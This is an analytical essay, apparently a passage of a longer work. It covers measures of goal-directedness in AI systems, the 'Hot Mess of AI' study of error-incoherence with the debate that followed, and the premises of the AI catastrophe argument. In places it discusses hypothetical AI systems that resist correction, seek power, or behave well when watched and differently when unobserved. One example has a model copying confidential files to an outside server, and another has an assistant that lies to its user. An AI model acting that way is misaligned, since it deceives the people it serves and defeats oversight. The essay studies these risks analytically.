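Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives a rule that maps the system's inputs to its outputs, and an agent description names a function that the system optimises. The better description predicts the behaviour well without being too complicated. A falling stone is better described by physics, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose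 strong moves without looking ahead. Although this network is purely reactive, it is natural to describe it as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and the device description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule. An observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Let M_d be the probability that the observed actions have on average across all the device rules under consideration, each weighted by its prior plausibility, and let M_g be the same average across all the goals. The probability that the system is an agent is then

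P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Agents need not always act optimally. Each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over values of ε.

Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each up, down, left or right, and each is the single best move for reaching an exit. If the hypothesis that the robot goes to the exit gives the best move a probability of 0.9 each time, it gives the whole path a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Random movement would give the same path a probability of 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. An observer who began with even odds between the two hypotheses would now favour the first by more than 300,000 to 1.

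Random movement is a weak alternative to compare against, though. Suppose the exit is at the right-hand end of a straight corridor. The rule "always go right", with the same allowance for error, also gives the path a probability of 0.35, so the odds between the rule and the exit stay even however many times the robot runs down that corridor. Now suppose the corridor turns upward after five squares, and the robot goes right five times and then up five times. "It goes to the exit" again gives 0.35. "Always go right" gives each upward move a third of the remaining 0.1, so the whole path has a probability of about 0.00000002, and the odds favour the exit by about 14 million to 1. If the robot had kept pushing against the wall at the bend, the odds would have favoured the rule by the same amount. Only layouts in which the two descriptions predict different moves can distinguish them, and in CoinRun's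 training levels the coin was always at the far right.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A device could respond only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability under each description, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
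|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |
| Heads for one balloon, then another; agents must keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
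| The same path; agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The slow route counts as agent-like because the balloon was hard to reach, so the method can classify a path as goal-directed even when it is inefficient. The last two rows are more troubling, because the triangle's path is identical in both and the verdict depends on which goals the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this, presenting the result as an observer's subjective probability and calling their definition relative.

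Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. A policy qualifies if it earns little reward in the test environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions. They checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path straight to the goal's former position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, as did a path to the goal's actual position. A path that wandered at random unless it reached a memorised route had a probability of 0.07.

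These scripts were written to be clear cases, so the test shows that the arithmetic works but shows little about how it would classify a trained network. The devices were also weak alternatives to agents because they could sense only the kind of cell in front of them. A device with a compass pointing at the old goal would have predicted the path to it as well as any agent could. The researchers say that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

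The calculation does not settle whether the goal or the capability failed, because the path to the old position is equally probable whether the policy ignores the moved goal or cannot detect it. Langosco and colleagues attribute the failure to the goal only when they name the result goal misgeneralization.

### Systems that reach a target set

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimization process without relying on rival descriptions. The definition is meant to cover both an algorithm searching for the best value of x and people improving a nail factory. Flint defines optimization as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations. That part must do so from any point in a much broader set, called the basin, and despite disturbances along the way.

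CoinRun fits this definition if the system is the whole level, including the agent. From many different layouts, and despite monsters and pits, the level ends up with the agent at the far right. That description does not mention what the agent wants, and an observer could check it without knowing which part of the level is the agent. A commenter on Flint's essay used the definition to explain what it means to be good at something. A task is an environment together with a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that set. The observer chooses the target, so whether an object counts as skilled does not depend on what it is trying to do.

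Philosophers of science had similar ideas decades earlier, when trying to explain talk of purpose in biology in terms of observable patterns. In the 1950s, R. B. Braithwaite described what he called plasticity, a purposive system's ability to reach the same end in many different circumstances and by different causal routes. Ernest Nagel described systems in which a change that would disturb the end state causes another part to change in a way that compensates. He also required that the parts be able to vary independently, to exclude cases like a ball in a bowl, where the ball's displacement by itself fixes the force that pulls it back.

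Flint's definition has no such requirement, so a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl counts as an optimizing system. This is acceptable if the definition is only meant to capture direction, since the ball reaches the same place from many starting points, but nobody would call the ball skilled.

One reader of the essay asked how small a target set has to be, and whether a set with just one configuration fewer than the whole would qualify. Another doubted that death or disorder could be a target, since most arrangements of matter are dead or disordered, so the set would not be small. A third thought the condition about disturbances was redundant, because a push that leaves the system inside the basin just gives it a new starting point. The definition's main gap is that it has no scale for judging whether reaching one outcome is a greater achievement than reaching another.

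### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply such a scale. They measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function U than by assuming that it chooses at random. The assumption has to allow for every level of competence. So for each average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, which in technical terms has maximum entropy. The score of the actual policy π is

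MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

D ranges over the system's decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U, and E_π is the average over the actual policy's behavior. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the decision, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it.

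Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting π′ does the same, and its average natural log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Longer tasks allow higher scores. If the ten-move robot always took the single best of four moves, it would score 10 × log 4, or about 13.9.

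A mouse that goes the wrong way a fifth of the time might be only mildly interested in cheese, or it might be very hungry and have a poor sense of smell. The score is 0.19 in both cases, because a single parameter, called rationality, sets how sharply π′ favours better options and reflects both weak motivation and weak ability. This is a defect if the aim is to diagnose the mouse's errors, but it is necessary for a measure that is neutral between the two explanations.

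The measure does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that a simple correction is to make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. A definition of the dangerous pattern should adopt this correction, because the pattern concerns outcomes that a system brings about.

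If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, a bottle cap can again be assigned an objective. Any policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those choices. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer restrict the utility function to other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They note that scoring a language model against the text it writes would be uninformative.

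In experiments on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the scores behaved much as a measure of skill should. They fell toward zero as the researchers made the policy more random. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score fell, because more policies would do well and success was weaker evidence of direction. However, when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the best policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

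The comparison is only with random choice, so a robot that always goes right gets the maximum score for pursuing the exit of a straight corridor. The agents-and-devices comparison is stricter in this respect because it also compares against fixed rules.

### Absent and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for behavioural accounts of purpose, and both have reappeared in the current debate. One is that the thing sought may not exist. A cat can wait at a mousehole with no mouse inside, and no account based on reaching the goal explains what it is waiting for. The other is that any behaviour reliably leads to many results, and an account based on results cannot identify which one is the goal.

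Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. They argue that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, so every agent counts as directed at anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the goal-directedness score is zero for any utility the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if zero is also the highest possible score there, all behaviours are equally directed at the missing cheese. This reading seems strained, because zero on this scale means no evidence of goal-directedness beyond chance. Their example of a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes has the same problem. If the utility depends only on ending up in the hole, every policy achieves the same utility, so the only maximum-entropy policy is random choice and every mouse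 scores zero.

A directedness score of zero is uninformative for a mouse that methodically searches every corner of an empty grid. Learning that it is looking for cheese requires putting it in grids that contain some. Directedness therefore has to be assessed over a range of environments in which the outcome is possible but not inevitable. Even then, a definition based on outcomes leaves out part of what talk of goals can express. The agent that chases the keys in its inventory display never gets them in any environment, so a neutral observer can only report that it stays near the display.

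The problem of multiple goals is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat it now or later, and whether it just wants to stop being hungry. It might also be searching for something yellow. They find no general way to distinguish a system directed at one state of affairs from one directed at the same state with an added condition.

Experiments can separate some of these candidates. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Its behaviour in training had been directed at both yellow things and lines, and the new mazes showed which of the two it would follow. No finite set of mazes will separate every candidate, so attributing a goal means choosing one of those that remain.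 Someone who only describes directedness can list them all and wait for a situation that separates them.

Side effects can also be wrongly counted as outcomes that a system pursues. A delivery van that always takes the same road reliably wears it down, but it would be odd to say the van is directed at wearing down the road. Testing for Braithwaite's plasticity rules out the wear. If someone closes the road, the van compensates by taking another and still delivers its parcel, but it does nothing to keep wearing down the old road.

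### What each definition decides

None of these definitions requires the system to have an internal goal. Even the behavioural objective only summarises what the system does. The definitions differ on whether a failure lies in the goal or in the capability.

Inverse reinforcement learning splits behaviour into a planner and a reward, so using it already involves diagnosing whether the capability or the goal failed. A method that Rajcic and Søgaard credit to Tom Everitt and colleagues also makes that diagnosis, by design. It measures a system's capabilities in controlled environments, works out the best behaviour those capabilities allow, and treats any shortfall as a lack of willingness. The method is useful for settling a diagnosis, but it can't be used to describe the hazard before the diagnosis is settled.

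Flint's definition, the agents-and-devices comparison and maximum entropy goal-directedness leave both questions open, and parts of them can be combined into usable versions of the two clauses. The observer first chooses an outcome O, a range of environments where O is possible but not inevitable, and some simple baselines, including random choice and fixed rules. A system is skilled at bringing about O if it does so much more often than the baselines. It is directed at O if it succeeds from varied starting points and still brings about O by changing course when its usual route is blocked.

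By this standard, the CoinRun agent is skilled at reaching the far right and directed at it. It is not directed at the coin, because it generally runs past a coin placed anywhere else. Both sides of the original dispute can accept these statements, because they don't explain why the agent runs past the coin.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since every measure only shows how well some formal model fits the system. They are right that the observer chooses the outcome, the environments and the rivals. But a measure can be neutral without being objective, because two people who disagree about an agent's goal can agree on those choices in advance and then get the same result. Their argument about interaction raises a more serious practical problem. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on how the other will reason,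 and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. For systems that deal with people or with each other, an observer may have to settle for rough counts of how often an outcome occurs.

The choice of O is also where a neutral description is most likely to miss a danger. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a policy may score low because nobody thought to measure the variable it is directed at. An algorithm can search over many utility functions, but only those defined on variables that someone has chosen to record.

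## Consistency between runs and persistence in new situations

The fourth clause requires a system to keep bringing about the same outcome when its situation changes. People often call such a system coherent, but they also use that word for two other properties. A dispute in 2026 was largely about which of these properties a team of researchers had measured.

Suppose a company gives a coding agent the same task a hundred times. If the agent goes wrong in the same way each time, it is consistent between runs. If it works toward one result throughout a run, without undoing its own work, it is steady within the run. If it still brings about that result when the company changes the task, the tools or the supervision, it is persistent. An agent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that picked a target at random at the start of each run and pursued it throughout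 would be steady within runs but inconsistent between them. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer to every question is consistent between runs, even though it isn't pursuing any result.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured consistency between runs. They wanted to know whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

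Their method adapts a standard piece of statistics that splits a predictor's expected error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the correct value, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around their average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead took one trained language model and gave it the same question many times. Its answers vary because such a model chooses each word partly at random, and because the researchers sometimes varied the worked examples placed before the question. For each question,

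Error = Bias² + Variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Over a set of questions q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

Error-incoherence = Σᵢ Variance(qᵢ) / Σᵢ Error(qᵢ).

A value of 0 means every error repeats the model's average behaviour, and a value of 1 means every error departs from it.

The simplest case is a single test that a model passes (output 1) or fails (output 0), with a target of 1. A model that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 1, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 1 in half its runs has an average squared error of 0.5. Its mean output is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.25. Each output is also 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.25.

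| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs 1 in half its runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Outputs 1 in nine runs out of ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The last column equals the pass rate in every row because, for a pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p. With several tests, error-incoherence is the average of the pass rates, weighted by how often the model fails each test. A high value therefore means that most failures occur on tests the model often passes.

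### Longer reasoning

The team tested models that were at the frontier in summer 2025: Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. All of them can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks had known targets, because bias is only defined relative to one:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both multiple choice;
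- SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems from real software projects, in which the model writes code and automatic tests check it;
- questions about matters such as self-preservation and willingness to accept changes to a training objective, with a labelled safe answer.

The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. On the two knowledge tests, they collected three answers for each of ten different sets of worked examples. They asked the frontier models to give a probability for every option, so the models could express doubt instead of guessing. On SWE-bench, they applied the pass/fail arithmetic above to each automated test.

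They then grouped the questions by how long the model had reasoned, or how many actions it had taken, and computed error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length on every task. The slopes differed between models on SWE-bench, where o3-mini had the lowest starting value and the steepest rise. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models had almost the same levels and slopes at every size, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. For a version of the safety questions without answer options, the team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists scattered. The scatter also generally grew with length. In one example, picked because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched in almost every sample between two opposite answers to a question about being disconnected.

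Questions that call for long reasoning are also harder, but difficulty alone could have either raised or lowered error-incoherence, since a test so hard that the model always fails it contributes only bias. The result is therefore not trivial, contrary to one commenter's argument that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

To separate length from difficulty, the team split each question's samples at their median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

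A second critic of the study suggested instead that the split comes from the questions. For many of them, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short chain can, which would produce the same pattern in any model. This explanation is untested, and it fits multiple-choice questions better than coding problems, which have no short list of answers. The critic does not dispute the correlation with length, but questions whether it reveals anything about the models. The correlation may still be enough for someone who wants to predict how failures on long tasks will look.

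### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent, because bias fell with size about as fast as on the easy questions while variance fell much more slowly. The team calls this last trend noisy, and on the hardest MMLU questions it also appeared for the Gemma3 family but not for Llama3.

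Two further settings support the claim that more capable systems are often less coherent. One is an opinion survey that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations, by intelligence, and six others ranked the same entities by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. But the second group judged how well each entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and how much it undermines itself, not what share of its error varies between runs.

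The other is a controlled experiment. The researchers wrote an ordinary optimizer that walks downhill, in steps of fixed length, on a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained language-model-style networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict its next step. Then they let each network walk for 2,048 steps on its own predictions and measured where it ended up relative to b. Error-incoherence rose steadily along the walk. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, and the team infers that a network learns the correct objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

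Variance here means the scatter among the end points of walks from 4,096 different starting points. The networks always took their most probable next step, so repeated runs from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The experiment therefore measures how tightly a network's walks from different starting points converge, which is close to directedness and is not consistency between runs.

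CoinRun shows how much this choice matters. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained collected the coin in about 59 percent of its test levels. If it always moves the same way in a given level, every failure repeats, so its error-incoherence is 0 when each level is treated as a separate task. When the levels are treated as samples of a single task, its error-incoherence is 0.59. Yet the agent headed right in every level. A measure based on distance to the coin does not capture that regularity, because the agent's behaviour is not directed at the coin.

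### Averaging several answers

The last experiment tested averaging as a remedy. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32, and compared ten groups with one another. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. If users averaged 32 answers from a model whose error was half bias and half variance, at 0.25 each, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to about 0.03, even though the model itself would be the same.

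So the measure describes a model together with how people use it. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is mostly impractical for systems that act in the world, because nobody can reset the world and try again. They expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance similarly.

### Unable or unwilling

The model that always outputs 0 might be unable to pass the test, or it might be able to pass but reliably do something else. Its bias is 1 in both cases. Like the maximum-entropy score, bias doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so two people who disagree about why the model fails can agree on its bias.

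Hägele and colleagues write that failures dominated by bias correspond to "systematic misalignment", which they gloss as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and that failures dominated by variance will resemble industrial accidents. Their whole argument about future AI depends on this interpretation, but measuring bias and variance does not establish it. A language model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a false belief about physics, in whatever sense it has beliefs, rather than a wrong objective.

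The team further divides bias into the average deviation of the model's behaviour from its training objective and the deviation of that objective from what the designers wanted. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in a powerful system trained on a badly specified objective. This division distinguishes the two standards for "unintended", the reward and the designers' wishes, but it does not separate inability from unwillingness, because a system can fall short of its training objective for either reason.

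RobertM (2026) made this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, soon after the study appeared. The title names Anthropic, the AI company whose research programme produced the study. He distinguished bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a lack of propensity. He argued that the small networks in the bowl experiment are plainly not misaligned in the second sense, because they just could not follow the path, so their bias is almost no evidence about a superintelligent system that might be misaligned in that sense.

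A co-author replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a propensity is only a tendency to behave in some way, and a lack of ability can cause one. He suggested that RobertM might have meant intention. This is a sound defence of the measure, because bias records a tendency to miss the target. But if inability can produce the same bias as a wrong objective, bias cannot be read as misalignment, and finding that it dominates does not yet show consistent pursuit of anything.

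In any case, the four-clause formulation requires more than bias. RobertM pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every input counts as extremely coherent, as does a rock. The author accepted this for the broken model but said the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies a training objective and a way to score the rock against it. One commenter defended the study by saying that it tries to project what happens at high capability, so barely capable objects are irrelevant. That is fair, but this defense implies that bias indicates danger only in a system already known to be skilled, and bias does not measure skill.

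### What run-to-run variance rules out

RobertM raised a more damaging objection about rare failures. He imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all its error is variance, so it is highly incoherent by the team's definition. He asked why that should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests.

The author answered that this would be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal it was not trained for, the goal would vary between copies and over time, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to accumulate. He made an exception for models trained directly toward a bad goal.

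Under pass/fail scoring, a model that passes in 999 runs out of 1,000 has a squared bias of one in a million, a variance of almost exactly one in a thousand, and an error-incoherence of 0.999. In the run that fails, it may have made a slip, or it may have spent the entire run carefully copying confidential files to an outside server. Either counts as one failure. The author is right about copies, because a thousand copies of this model would rarely be doing the same wrong thing at once. His claim about time is weaker. The study found that long runs differ more from one another, but an agent that picks a new target for each run and sticks to it would also produce that pattern. Another author acknowledged in the same discussion that the study had not examined whether errors within a single transcript are correlated.

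A commenter named David Johnston made the best case for taking the study as evidence about unintended goals. He began with the familiar worry that skill carries over to new situations further than good aims do. A system with powerful general abilities and a wrong objective should fail consistently, since it knows the best move for its objective and has no reason to vary it. He cited the CoinRun agent as an example. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against that picture. The inference would not hold for an agent that sampled a new objective for each run, but Johnston thought such an agent would be unstable, because an agent that could lose track of yesterday's state might sample another objective today and end up flailing. He called the evidence extremely weak but was glad that somebody had found a way to study the question.

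Johnston made an exception for situations in which randomising is at least as good as any fixed choice. Another commenter thought this exception covered many cases. In many games the best strategy is to randomise, so an optimal player's moves vary from one game to the next. A measure applied to those moves would classify expert play as mostly noise, but the same measure applied to who wins would not. The fourth clause concerns outcomes, such as who wins, rather than actions.

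The sharpest disagreement was about deception. RobertM complained that the study assumes away systems that behave well until they have an opportunity to do otherwise. The author replied that such a system clearly counts as biased, since it consistently achieves a specific outcome people do not want. They can both be right. The system's bias would be large when averaged over situations in which it acts on the opportunity. In a test where it behaves well, the only errors recorded would be honest mistakes, which may vary from run to run. Taking more samples in that test would not show how the system behaves when it has the opportunity.

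### What the revision changed

RobertM also disputed the summary of the results on model size. According to the abstract, larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but he replied that in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased. For Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. The author answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings, the survey and the bowl experiment, show a robust increase. Neither of those measures variation between runs of a language model, so RobertM has the stronger argument, though he first overstated his case and corrected it after Johnston objected. The author's considered conclusion, more modest than the abstract, was that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task,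 while the effect of length is extremely robust.

Hägele and colleagues conceded a good deal about their wording. One wrote that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. Another apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, they use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where they had previously written "evidence". They removed a paragraph warning that incoherent AI is not safe AI and that industrial accidents can do serious harm. In its place, they added a paragraph explaining that the need for well-defined targets limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

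The paper changed less. Its appendices use the narrower term "error-incoherence", but the abstract keeps "incoherence" and the sentence about larger models that RobertM disputed. The caption he quoted, which equates bias with misalignment, also remains.

### Which changes of situation count

The study varied the random choices within an answer, the worked examples before a question, and, in the bowl experiment, the starting point. A claim of persistence has to cover larger changes than these, as an old thought experiment shows.

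Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, describes a robot with a camera and a laser. Its whole program is to keep moving forward, sweeping its camera around, and firing at any part of the image whose blue component exceeds a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot exists to get rid of blue objects. Its behavior is consistent, because it would do the same on every run, and steady, because it would continue for as long as the run lasted.

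If someone puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram every time it enters, to no effect. If someone covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot does not resist, does not correct for the lens afterwards, and fires at yellow things.

| Situation | What the robot fires at | "It destroys blue objects" | "It fires at whatever its camera registers as blue" |
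|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room | Blue objects | Fits | Fits |
| Room with a hologram | The hologram, without effect | Fails | Fits |
| Inverting lens | Yellow objects | Fails | Fits |

The description in the last column holds under every change, but it describes the robot's own actions, so it is as uninformative about outcomes in the world as the bottle cap's objective. In terms of outcomes, the robot persistently destroys blue objects only in places without holograms or lenses.

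Alexander adds that if the robot had a side module with human-level intelligence and were taught what a hologram is, it would understand that it was failing but still fire at the hologram. He concludes that the robot executes behaviours and does not maximise anything. He also rejects attributing a more complicated goal to the robot, with an exception for holograms, and compares this to overfitting a curve.

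The neutral description does not need so strong a conclusion. In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves the same way but does have a goal. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that a blue cell will change colour if shot, and assigns negative value to blue cells. It would also fire at the hologram, because its model of the world cannot represent projectors. Someone who only records outcomes treats the two robots alike, which is correct for the situations in the table. Another commenter thought that a robot of the second kind might also reduce the blue it sees by altering its own camera. If so, the two robots would behave differently in a room where the camera was within reach, and the goal would matter for predicting what happens.

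No system could keep pursuing the same outcome through every conceivable change in its situation. A human guard ordered to shoot at blue uniforms would also fire at a good enough hologram, at least once. A claim of persistence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a range of situations. "The robot persistently destroys blue objects" is true in ordinary rooms but false in rooms with projectors, so people who disagree about it may only be thinking of different rooms.

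A similar effect may explain the results of the survey of intelligence and coherence. When it was first published, readers suggested that people judge an entity in the places where they expect to find it. A thermostat stays on a wall, where it seems to pursue a single goal. A person behaves differently across many more kinds of situation, which can look like incoherence even if the person is far better than the thermostat at getting results in all of them.

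A claim about a dangerous system should name a range that includes situations that separate the outcome from what usually accompanies it, as the projector does for the robot, and situations in which something blocks the usual route, above all those in which people intervene. A coloured lens is enough to defeat the blue-seeking robot. A system that noticed the lens and took it off would be much harder to stop, and calling both persistent because they behave alike in ordinary rooms would hide the difference.

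Finally, the range has to include the situations the system will meet once people rely on it, as far as anyone can foresee them. The change from testing to real use is one of these. Testers can imitate real use, with realistic tasks and no sign that anyone is watching, but a capable system might still be able to tell the difference. For such a system, good behaviour over any range of tests supports only a claim about how it behaves in tests. Extending that claim to real use takes a further argument about whether the system can detect the difference and whether its behaviour would change if it did.

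## Whether the safety argument survives, premise by premise

The usual argument that trained AI systems could cause a catastrophe refers to goals at nearly every step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lays it out roughly as follows. Some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity. Some of these will develop goals that conflict with people's and will seek power to achieve them. People will then permanently lose control of their future. Even the first premise, about capability, assumes systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods.

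A version that both sides of the CoinRun dispute could accept would run:

1. Training leaves a system's behaviour in new situations undetermined.
2. Some of the behaviours it leaves open are skilled.
3. Skilled behaviour that brings about an unwanted outcome can be far worse than incompetence.
4. Some systems that behave this way gain power or resist correction.
5. Some of them behave acceptably while people are watching and differently when nobody is.

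Premises 1 to 3 make a serious failure possible, and premises 4 and 5 explain why people might not notice or stop it in time.

### Behaviour that training leaves open

Shah and colleagues already state the first premise without mentioning goals in their general account of misgeneralization. Training picks one function f_θ from a large family according to its score on the training data, where θ is the network's adjustable numbers. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on that data and behave differently on other inputs. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, the tendency of a given network and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others.

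In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a small grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. They trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around, and then ran it for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps it had often destroyed every monster, yet it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced a grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

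Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that systems misgeneralize to some degree. But he argues that, much as in humans, the range and likelihood of misgeneralization shrink as systems become more capable and train on more varied situations. An agent trained only on mazes may hoard keys, but a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to. The shield experiment supports him in cases where training can vary the relevant feature.

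But broad training does not guarantee that a system will behave as intended in new situations. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked a question first ("What's 6?"). They also point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training, such as the absence of a major world war or the low price of clean water in rich countries. Even if a system has read about such wars, it may never have acted during one.

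The premise holds as a claim about what can happen, but none of this shows how often training goes wrong. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so, as they acknowledge, the examples reveal little about its frequency.

### Skill, and the systems that testers reject

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must be met before a system can misgeneralize skilfully. Its training must be varied enough to teach abilities that transfer to new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. They consider both conditions weak, since almost every real problem requires varied training and complex tasks contain many proxies. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee the failure, but they suggest that the varied training that makes a system useful also helps it stay skilled when its behaviour is no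 longer what people wanted.

Hadshar objects that, in real settings, a wrong goal often comes with a capability failure. For example, a system that learns from its training pictures that tumours photographed beside a ruler are malignant will do badly at recognising malignant tumours in a more varied set of pictures. Developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so visibly, so the worst cases may never occur outside the laboratory.

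The objection is stronger when stated in neutral terms, because testers don't need to know why a system fails to bring about the intended outcome in order to reject it. The systems that reach users will then be those whose unwanted behaviour the tests missed, which can happen in at least two ways.

One problem is that the world can change after deployment. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She liked to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants, and it would have passed every test its makers thought to run. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant presses her to go to a restaurant anyway, falsely assuring her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

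The other is that some systems keep learning in use, so no test comes between training and deployment. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent is so clumsy that any improvement at chopping increases its reward. A tester would be impressed by the agent when its reward peaks, but by then it has become good enough to strip most of its environments bare. A long period of almost no reward follows before it learns to leave some trees standing. In versions where regrowth could stop altogether, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

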